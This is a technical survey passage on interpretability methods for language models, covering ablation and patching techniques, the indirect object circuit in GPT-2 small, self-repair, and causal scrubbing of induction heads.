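Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's value can damage the model's output. The replacement deletes information that the component carried about the prompt, and it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, if a head's output on "The Eiffel Tower is in" is replaced with its output on "The Colosseum is in", later layers lose information about the Eiffel Tower and also receive evidence for the Colosseum. A value that conflicts with the rest of the prompt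 may even put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

Their alternative, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage. If M(x) is the model's prediction on prompt x, and M(x, a) is its prediction when the component's value is a, the method chooses

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between M(x, a) and M(x).

They find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than a*. This holds even for a random replacement, because its expected damage is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than a*. They argue that any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing, because a* contains no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do.

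On the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By Li and Janson's definition, then, nearly nine-tenths of the damage zero ablation measured for that component was spoofing. Optimal ablation also gave the ranking closest to the one from matched prompts, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

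They then repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with a trained constant in place of the noisy subject embeddings, and measured the share of the lost probability that each patch recovered on facts not used in training. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6%, compared with 20.2% for the best five-layer window with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The higher peak is partly due to the method, because they trained a separate constant for each component to maximise its recovery. That can't explain the lower values elsewhere, since the same training should have raised them too.

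Replacing the noise sharpened the results for attention at the last token, while Zhang and Nanda's replacement flattened the results for MLPs at the subject. The noise had distorted these results in opposite directions, so a researcher couldn't correct for it by discounting the original peaks.

### In what sense activation patching is a ground truth

Researchers judge attribution patching by how well it predicts activation patching, so activation patching serves as the ground truth for those estimates. For a given choice of prompts, component, replacement value, direction and metric, activation patching gives the exact effect of the intervention. Changing any of these five can change the result, so one result doesn't measure the component's importance in general.

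In the AND arrangement, restoring A alone changes nothing even though A carries half the relevant information. An unchanged answer is therefore easy to mistake for a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, treats it this way when patching values from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt.

Even a complete set of single patches can leave the mechanism open. Kadu and colleagues consider a component A that feeds B, with values a and b. If someone patches A, B recomputes, say to b = ma + c. If someone patches B, A stays at its clean value a₀. Now take the product

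(a − a₀)(b − ma − c).

Patching only A leaves the product's second factor at zero, and patching only B leaves its first factor at zero. Two theories of the output that differ by this product therefore make the same predictions for patching either one alone, but their predictions can differ when A and B are patched together. Connections in real models are not exactly linear, so single patches provide some evidence about the product. However, in 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the product's mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single patching.

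### Values the model would not produce by itself

Token replacement avoids noisy inputs, but the patched run is still a hybrid of two prompts, and its internal state may be one that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen even when both source states are natural. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its highest point gives a state at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the circle.

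Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates something that natural inputs don't. In one example, a small network outputs "class A" whenever any of three units is active. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. The result is zero or below on all natural inputs, so the unit is inactive. To turn a class B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), into class A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). In the new state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the third unit outputs 0.5 and the other two stay at zero. The network therefore produces the expected output through a unit that it never uses for natural class A inputs.

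Grant and colleagues also measured such divergence in real language models, but for interventions that add average differences, reconstruct states from learned features or change learned directions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested a milder intervention, copying a whole state from another prompt, in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. When a patch produced the expected answer, they reran it while keeping each later MLP neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer. If the answer then lost most of its support, the patch had relied on abnormal activity. This happened with none of the successful whole-state patches across tasks on verb agreement, pronouns and indirect objects.

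To test what the check could detect, they planted hidden pathways in the models and kept them inactive on all the test prompts. The check caught 80% to 94% of the patches that worked through a planted pathway when individual neurons left their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, it caught at most 2.6%. Measuring a patched state's distance from natural states could not replace the check, because on the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce states closer to natural ones than genuine successes did.

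## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small under all three methods

In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the missing word is the indirect object, the person who receives the bag. Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. A model can solve it by finding the names so far, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out these steps and how the heads pass information to one another. Other researchers have since tested new patching methods on the circuit that Wang and colleagues found.

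Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the repeated name by an average of 3.56. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, and its average probability was 49%.

### Patching from a sender to a receiver

The counterfactual prompts replace the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave the bag to". The grammar is the same and a name should still follow, but no name occurs twice, so the rule doesn't determine which one. Removing the repetition also exposes the heads that detect it, which swapping the two original names would hide because one name would still occur twice.

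Path patching measures how one head, the sender, affects the output through a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. Each measurement takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save every head's output.
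3. Run it on the original prompt again, with the sender's output set to its value from run 1 and every other head frozen at its value from run 2. The MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, giving the receiver the saved input and recomputing everything after it. The change in the logit difference from run 2 is the effect of the path.

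Run 3 freezes the other heads, so the sender's new value can't reach the receiver through them. It can still pass through MLPs, so a path that Wang and colleagues call direct may, strictly speaking, contain several edges. Nanda's simpler version subtracts the sender's old output from the receiver's input and adds the new one, which also closes the routes through MLPs.

The first two runs can be reused for every sender, so testing all 144 heads against one receiver takes at most 290 runs for each pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs. They kept the total manageable by working backwards. They first found the heads that affect the logits, then made those heads the next receivers and repeated the search.

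### From the logits back to the repeated name

With the logits as the receiver, five heads stood out at the last token. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly lowered the logit difference, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 greatly raised it. (L9H6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.)

The three heads that help the right answer are the name movers. Their attention from the last token to "Mary" averages 0.59, and they copy the name they attend to. To test this copying, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to names but lower their logits, so Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers. They speculate that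 these heads reduce the model's loss when it would otherwise be confidently wrong.

The next receivers were the name movers' queries, since something must direct these heads to "Mary" and away from "John". The heads with a large effect were L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". At the last token, they attend mostly to the second "John".

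An S-inhibition head could tell the name movers which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues made sentences in which the name, the position or both had changed, and patched the S-inhibition heads' whole outputs from those sentences. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 · p + 0.99 · t.

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for one that points to the other name. The token signal t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

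The last main search used the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John" as receivers and found two kinds of heads that locate the first "John". Duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, here "and". In ordinary text, an induction head continues a repeated sequence. After A B and then another A, it attends to B and predicts it. In this circuit, its output serves as a pointer to the first "John". Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, which record at "and" that the previous word was "John".

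Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with activations from sentences where the position was changed had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When only the name was changed, the effect was below 8%. So the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal, and the S-inhibition heads carry it to the end of the sentence.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
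| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Record at "and" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Do the same by way of "and" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
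| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Supply the answer when the name movers fail |

This account implies that the model should also struggle when "Mary" occurs twice. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting the same sentence about John had no such effect, which rules out the extra length as the cause. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

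### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on three-name sentences from the same template. Averaging within a template preserves the grammar but removes information about which name is repeated. The circuit's average logit difference differed from the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%, so its faithfulness was 87%.

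All the MLPs stayed intact in this test, so the 87% doesn't measure their contribution. The first MLP layer, MLP0, clearly matters, since knocking it out reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP layer had little effect, but knocking out all the later ones together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites another reason for caution, an artefact of replacing heads with averages that can make this circuit appear to perform better than the full model.

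A faithful circuit may still be incomplete. Suppose the model contains two separate mechanisms, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but removing that mechanism would leave the circuit with nothing and the model with a working copy. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete if

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every set K of heads in the circuit, where ∖K means that the heads in K have been knocked out. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so they sampled. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. When they built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One such set contained L2H2, L5H5, L5H8, L9H6 and L9H9. It mixes a previous-token head, two induction heads and two name movers, so it gives little idea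 of what the circuit lacks.

Minimality tests whether the circuit contains heads it doesn't need. A head passes if removing it after some set K of other heads changes the circuit's logit difference. For example, removing L5H5 after the other induction heads lowers the difference from 2.12 to 0.97. Every head passed, but the threshold was low enough that L9H0 and L11H9 passed with a change from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

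Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup name movers and the three weaker duplicate-token and induction heads. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit was therefore better, even though random knockouts easily showed it to be incomplete. Under the worst-case search for K, the two circuits did about equally badly.

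### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. With those heads still knocked out, they repeated the search for heads that directly affect the logits, and chose the eight strongest that had no other role as the backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. The rest attend to both names or mainly to "John". The knockout also made both negative name movers suppress "Mary" less strongly, and L10H7 even began to promote it.

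This compensation, called self-repair, makes patching a single head understate what the head does. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 directly, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3, and activation patching measures only the 0.2. Self-repair is a likely reason why noising L9H9 had such a small effect in the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, even though restoring it had the largest effect of any head.

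Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so would favor models with backup components. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still encourage it.

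Rushing and Nanda then replaced the outputs of single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair was common in later layers but very uneven. For the same head, it could be nearly absent on one token and more than make up for the lost effect on another. They argue that self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and remain visible after partial repair. Heads near the threshold for inclusion in a circuit can still be misclassified.

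#### Backup or brake

Much of the compensation after a head is removed occurs because later components stop cancelling its output, not because a component switches on, as the word "backup" suggests. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

The negative name movers suppress whichever name the name movers have already promoted. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced the input these heads receive from the name movers with its value on three-name sentences. The heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a difference of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

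Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this holds for self-repair in general. Instead of replacing a value outright, they move it in steps from its clean value (λ = 1) to its counterfactual value (λ = −1), and measure how much a later component contributes to the answer at each step. They fit the line

contribution = own + γ · λ.

The response of a component that responds only after a failure would stay flat and then rise, while a component that opposes the signal all along gives a straight line with negative γ. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line with negative γ. The other three may work by a different mechanism. The straight lines also show only that the response is gradual, since other smooth curves might fit equally well.

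Model components often oppose each other even without intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so whatever produces this pattern in newer models doesn't explain the compensation in GPT-2 small.

#### Finding backups on purpose

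A head that does nothing until other heads are removed looks irrelevant in the intact model, whichever method is used. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. The score for a ranking is the chance that a known backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. This method scored 0.941, compared with 0.650 for attribution patching and 0.603 for removing heads one at a time from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead, which did similar damage, gave only 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular.

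Gong and colleagues applied a refined form of attribution patching before and after removing the name movers, then ranked heads by the difference. This scored 0.938, compared with 0.665 for the same method on the intact model alone, so gradients were not the main problem.

Other tasks may lack comparable backup components. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the main circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models, then repeated the search, which used gradients to score edges. It found no strong, compact replacement in any of them, but the search could have missed a backup spread over many edges.

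### Attribution patching on the same task

Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on this task by restoring clean values in a prompt with the names swapped. Attribution patching's estimates were close to the activation patching results for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers except MLP0. They were poor for the residual stream, although the broad pattern across positions and layers was still recognisable.

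MLP0 is a special case because it acts as an extension of the embedding in GPT-2 small. Later layers use its output much as they would use the token embedding itself. Tokens are discrete, and a point halfway between "John" and "Mary" does not correspond to a name, so the gradient at one token poorly predicts the effect of replacing it with the other.

#### Why layer normalisation distorts large patches

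Attribution patching fails on the residual stream mainly because of layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a fixed length before it enters each component. Stretching the whole stream therefore has no effect, so the gradient in that direction is zero. A change at right angles to the stream passes through almost as if the rescaling were constant. A single head's output is usually small and nearly at right angles to the rest of the stream, whereas replacing the entire stream is a large change that is not close to a right angle.

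A stream of two numbers shows how large the error can be. Let the first number, k, be the same in both runs, and let the second be −s in the counterfactual run and s in the clean run. Dividing by the length turns the second number into −s/√(k² + s²) and s/√(k² + s²), so the true effect of the patch on it is

2s/√(k² + s²).

The gradient at the counterfactual value is k²/(k² + s²)^(3/2). Multiplying it by the difference, 2s, gives an estimate that is k²/(k² + s²) times the true effect. If the shared part is ten times as large as the changing part, the estimate captures 99% of the effect. If the two are equal, it captures half. If the changing part is three times as large as the shared part, it captures a tenth.

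Holding the rescaling factor constant, as Nanda does for edge estimates, makes the estimate exact in this example because the stream has the same length in both runs. This would be wrong for a model that uses the rescaling itself to compute something.

Layer normalisation also affects exact patching, since it produces some of the self-repair. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. If S is the original length and S′ the new one, Rushing and Nanda show that

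change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 directly, and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Ahmad and colleagues, studying true-or-false questions in four newer models, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to rescaling. They moved only one or two neurons towards their values on a matched prompt, which probably changed the stream's length much less than replacing a whole head's output with its output on unrelated text.

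#### Estimating every connection

Nanda also estimated the edges between all pairs of heads, with separate estimates for each receiver's query, key and value. Most were close to zero, and the largest included some of the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching:

- L8H6, an S-inhibition head, received strong input to its values from the two main induction heads and the duplicate-token head L3H0. It in turn affected the queries of several name movers.
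- L9H9, a name mover, received input to its query from the S-inhibition heads. It also affected the queries of the negative name movers, which fits the account in *Copy Suppression*.
- L5H5, an induction head, affected mostly S-inhibition heads but had no important inputs of its own. The link from the previous-token heads was missing.

The link is missing because Nanda's two prompts first differ at the third name, so no patching method could detect what the previous-token heads do at "and". With other prompts these heads are detectable, although attribution patching can still underestimate L4H11. Nanda describes the results as preliminary and didn't count how many of the known edges the estimates recovered. Later researchers automated both this kind of estimate and the backward search.

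### What each method would have found alone

Activation patching alone can show at which layers the information moves. When Nanda restored the residual stream one position at a time, the second "John" mattered up to about layer 7 and the last token from about layer 8. That points to the layers with the S-inhibition heads, and patching individual heads identifies them. But these results don't show what information the heads send, because the same pattern would appear if they copied the name "John" to the last token and later heads detected the duplicate there.

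Attribution patching would have found nearly the same heads and given a rough map of their connections, using a fraction of the compute. The investigator would have had to confirm the map with other methods, and would have misjudged MLP0, without which the model favours the wrong name.

Path patching established which heads act on the logits and which act through another head's query, key or value. It is also less affected by self-repair when the logits are the receiver, because run 3 freezes the later heads that would otherwise compensate. With an earlier receiver, run 4 recomputes those heads, so they can compensate. Path patching on the intact model would still have missed most of the backup name movers' importance, which Wang and colleagues recognised only after removing three heads together and searching again.

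## Testing a claim about paths in induction heads

Wang and colleagues used path patching to search for connections, one receiver at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues adapted it to test a complete claim about which paths from input to output matter for a behaviour. The researcher gives the claimed paths the clean input and all other paths the counterfactual input. If the claim is right, the output should not change.

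### One input for every path

In an ordinary run all paths share the same input, so the test needs a version of the network in which each path has its own. To build it, the experimenter finds every component whose output goes to more than one place and copies it, along with everything upstream, until each destination has a separate copy. The small network from earlier, with h = f₀(x) + x and y = h + f₁(h), becomes

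y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

It has four paths and now four inputs. When all four are equal, y is the ordinary output.

Suppose the claim is that f₁ does not use f₀'s output. Under this claim, the only unimportant path runs from x through f₀ and f₁ to y, starting at x₃. As before, f₀ doubles its input, and f₁ outputs −2 for each unit by which its input exceeds 1. With a clean input of 0 and a counterfactual input of 1, we set x₃ to 1 and the rest to 0. This is equivalent to patching the edge from f₀ to f₁. It lowers y from 0 to −2, so the claim is false.

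A second claim, that f₀ doesn't matter, passes the test on the same pair. Setting both x₃ and x₁ to 1 amounts to patching f₀ everywhere, which leaves y at 0 because f₀'s two effects cancel. When the inputs are swapped, the claim fails because y becomes 1 when it should be −1. Researchers therefore run the test on many pairs.

All the unimportant paths in a run receive the same counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues justify this with an example in which three components compute the same function and a fourth averages their outputs. If the three share a counterfactual input, the average is a value the network could have produced without intervention, whereas different inputs might give an average that matches no real input, and later layers could respond strangely. Sharing one input also saves computation, because the program can calculate repeated terms just once.

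### How much a claim leaves unexplained

Let G(x) be the ordinary output on the clean input x. Let G_H(x, x′) be the output when the paths that hypothesis H calls important receive x and the others receive the counterfactual input x′. The experimenter also chooses a measure of difference, δ, such as the absolute difference between two numbers. Three quantities follow:

- Average unexplained effect: the average of δ(G(x), G_H(x, x′)) over all pairs.
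- Average total effect: the average of δ(G(x), G(x′)), where every path receives the counterfactual input.
- Proportion explained: 1 − (average unexplained effect ÷ average total effect).

In the small network, the total effect is 1 in both directions. The claim that f₀ doesn't matter has an unexplained effect of 0 in one direction and 2 in the other, an average of 1, so it explains 0%. The claim that f₁ ignores f₀ has unexplained effects of 2 and 4, an average of 3, so it explains −200%. A negative score means the patched network's output is further from the original output than the output on the counterfactual input is.

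Because δ is calculated for each pair before averaging, errors in opposite directions can't cancel. A researcher could instead compare the patched model's average loss with the original model's, which allows cancellation and is sometimes useful. For example, if half the prompts are about which of two animals is bigger and half are about which is smaller, the model's general preference for common animal names helps on some prompts and hurts on others, so its effects cancel in the average.

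Mistakes in the hypothesis can cancel out in the same way. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) describes a program that should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in the list is 1 or −1 at random, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it. Replacing the last number with another random draw leaves the error at 2 half the time, lowers it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis appears to explain everything. Averaging the absolute change for each list instead gives an unexplained effect of 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score for the indirect object circuit has the same weakness because it also compares averages.

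Averaging absolute differences can still hide large errors on a few inputs, which the model may handle by another mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) raises a related objection to the usual search methods, which return one circuit for a whole dataset without checking that the model processes all the examples the same way. The score can also mislead when a model is nearly always right and confident. Replacing the model's whole input then raises the loss enormously, which makes the denominator so large that even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%.

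### The textbook account of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction heads in a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts. The metric was the loss on each token, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They used the attention patterns to identify L0H0 as a previous-token head and L1H5 and L1H6 as induction heads.

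One of their examples is a song lyric in which "I missed you so bad" is followed by "I missed you so". The first time, the model expects "much" after "so". The second time, it correctly predicts "bad". The textbook account, from Elhage and colleagues, makes three claims about what the induction head uses:

- Its key at "bad" depends only on L0H0, which has recorded there that the previous token was "so".
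- Its query at the second "so" depends only on that token's embedding.
- Its value at "bad" depends only on that token's embedding.

The query matches the key, so the head attends to "bad" and copies it. Elhage and colleagues presented this as the minimal mechanism and noted that real heads might do something more complex.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the zero point of the scale by giving every path through the two induction heads a different text, drawn at random. This changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token. A score of 0% therefore means that a hypothesis does no better than the claim that the two heads are irrelevant, and 100% means that it reproduces the original loss on every token.

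| Hypothesis | Value | Query | Key | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With same-position paths | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| With a three-token window | 86.2% | 59.5% (query and key jointly) | | 55.2% |
| With paths for repeated tokens | | | | 73.5% |

Each separate test left the head's other two inputs intact. When tested together, the three claims explained only 28.2% of what these heads contribute, so the textbook account leaves out most of it.

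The first refinement came from the attention patterns in the first layer, where several heads attend partly to the current token. That part of their output is a transformed copy of the token, which the induction heads could have learned to read as well as the embedding itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added the eight paths from the current token through the first-layer heads to the query, and eight similar paths to the value. For the key, they allowed paths through all eight heads, but only from the token just before "bad". The total rose to 48.6%, with almost no improvement from the key.

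That suggested the key also used earlier tokens. L0H6 attends to several recent tokens, which would let an induction head match a longer sequence, such as "missed you so", instead of "so" alone. Allowing three tokens for both the query and the key raised their joint score from 52.5% to 59.5%, and the total to 55.2%. Later evidence from a larger model fits this. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) studied five induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B on sequences where a repeated token had been followed by different tokens. The heads generally used the context before the repeated token to attend to the right successor.

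#### Finding what the hypothesis had missed

To find the remaining errors, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined one text at a time, averaging over many counterfactual texts. This time they kept the sign of the difference in loss, marking each token by whether the patched model's loss was higher or lower than the original's. In an article about a musician, the patched model's loss was higher on repeated names such as "Newport". It was lower on "Jazz" in "Newport Jazz Festival", because "Newport Folk Festival" had come just before. The original model predicted "Folk" by induction, and the patched model, being worse at induction, predicted it less strongly.

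They inferred that L1H5 does two jobs. Besides induction, it treats the appearance of a token as evidence that the token will appear again, whatever came before it. They call this parroting. If they were right, the hypothesis should do worse on repeated tokens in general than on tokens where induction helps. The unexplained effect was 0.777 against a baseline of 1.444 for repeated tokens, and 0.219 against 0.907 for induction, which works out to about 46% and 76% explained. (The full-dataset baseline in this comparison is 0.432, not the 0.702 of the main experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference, so these two percentages are best compared only with each other.)

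Parroting requires the head's key to contain the token it is about to copy. Adding the paths that carry this token into L1H5's key raised the total score to 73.5%. The parroting explanation is plausible, but the separate result on repeated tokens supports it more strongly than the higher score does, because adding the right paths would have raised the score even if the reason for adding them were wrong.

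### Heads that recognise a number

The second experiment used GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. The models tend to continue with a somewhat larger number, and round numbers are more likely. To find which heads use the value of N, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested each head in turn by giving all the paths through it a prompt with a different number. They compared this with adding random noise to the input, as in causal tracing.

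In GPT-2 small, patching with noise identified more heads than patching with counterfactual prompts, including L5H6 and L6H1. The model normally continued with a number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when L5H6 received the noisy input and to 83.9% when L6H1 did. With a different number in place of the noise, the rates were 88.0% and 88.3%, respectively. The two heads therefore probably help the model recognise that the prompt contains a number, without affecting which number comes next. The counterfactual prompts always contained a number too, so the test using them excluded these heads by design.

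To build a hypothesis automatically, they ranked the heads by these individual effects and added them one at a time to the list of important heads. A hypothesis with only L9H1 and L8H8 explained 72.8%, and one with eight of the 144 heads explained 98.0%. They warn that this greedy method is far from optimal.

### What a good score leaves open

A large unexplained effect refutes a hypothesis for the inputs tested. A small unexplained effect is weaker evidence in the hypothesis's favor, because proving it would require running every possible input, and a random sample can easily miss rare inputs with large errors. The result also applies only to the kind of text tested, since paths that cancel on that text may not cancel on other text.

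A hypothesis can also pass while leaving out much of the mechanism, just as a faithful circuit can be incomplete. For example, if the output is the majority vote of five identical components, a hypothesis that names any three of them has an unexplained effect of zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore describe their score as a measure of sufficiency, not completeness. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) takes up the same problem for circuits in general and proves that a behaviour can have more than one circuit. Itedefines a circuit as any sparse set of edges that preserves the behaviour to within a chosen tolerance.

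Even a complete list of paths wouldn't show what they compute. The value path at "bad" matters, but it could carry either the token itself or the meaning of the word, and the test gives the same score in both cases. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates these possibilities with a different intervention, which patches a head's output into a new context and checks whether the head promotes only the next token of a word or the later ones too. A head that promotes later tokens probably carries a representation of the whole word.

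### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that also tests claims about what each component represents. It came from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also worked. Suppose the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. Then an experimenter should be able to replace A's value on the list 5, 6, 7 with its value on 8, 0, 4, since both lists start with a number above 3. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement of this kind that the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output, and gives random inputs to the parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis. Path patching is the special case with no claims about what the components represent. It needs only two inputs for each run, while causal scrubbing combined as many as 51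 to test one hypothesis about a small model that checks parentheses.

This test is stricter, but it can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. For example, if the lists that start with a number above 3 are exactly the lists with an even sum, the test can't show which feature A detects.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, from the same research programme, tested the textbook account on a two-layer model of the same design. The value, query and key claims recovered 90%, 51% and 79% of the loss when tested separately, but only 35% together. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, because they compare average losses and cover only tokens after which induction tends to help. In both experiments, however, the combined account fell far short of a full explanation, and adding same-position paths and a three-token window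 improved it.

The final version made a more specific claim about three first-layer heads and recovered 86% of the loss. These heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token, which gives the same output as attending to the current token alone. The experimenters split each head's output into the output it would give if it attended only to the current token, plus a remainder. When computing the queries, they then took the remainder from a different text. This test on the queries still recovered 97% of the loss, so the remainder hardly affected them. Splitting a component's output into a sum in this way lets experimenters test a claim about paths for only part of what the component does.

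People disagree about how good a score has to be. One early commenter worried that causal scrubbing is too strict for a real circuit to pass. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, replied in effect that a true hypothesis should survive the replacements it permits, but later admitted to being "pretty confused" about what the percentages mean. Shlegeris suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concede that they haven't shown that their score is linked to success at such tasks.

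### Keeping the number of paths manageable

The copied network has one input for every path, and each extra layer doubles the number of paths. Testing one hypothesis is still feasible because most copies repeat the same calculation. Finding a good hypothesis is harder. In the induction experiment, this required visual inspection and prior knowledge of a two-layer model, and neither helps much in a model with dozens of layers.

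One response is to discard components before patching begins. *APP* scores attention heads with a pruning method normally used to make models smaller. The ordinary version uses each head's weights and activations, and tends to remove heads that matter only for a particular task. A second version uses the difference between each head's activations on the clean and counterfactual prompts. It keeps these task-specific heads but can remove necessary heads that behave the same on both prompts. *APP* keeps any head that either version selects, then runs automated path patching on those heads. Pruning removed 56% of heads on average, and the whole procedure reduced the computation by 60% to 93% in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

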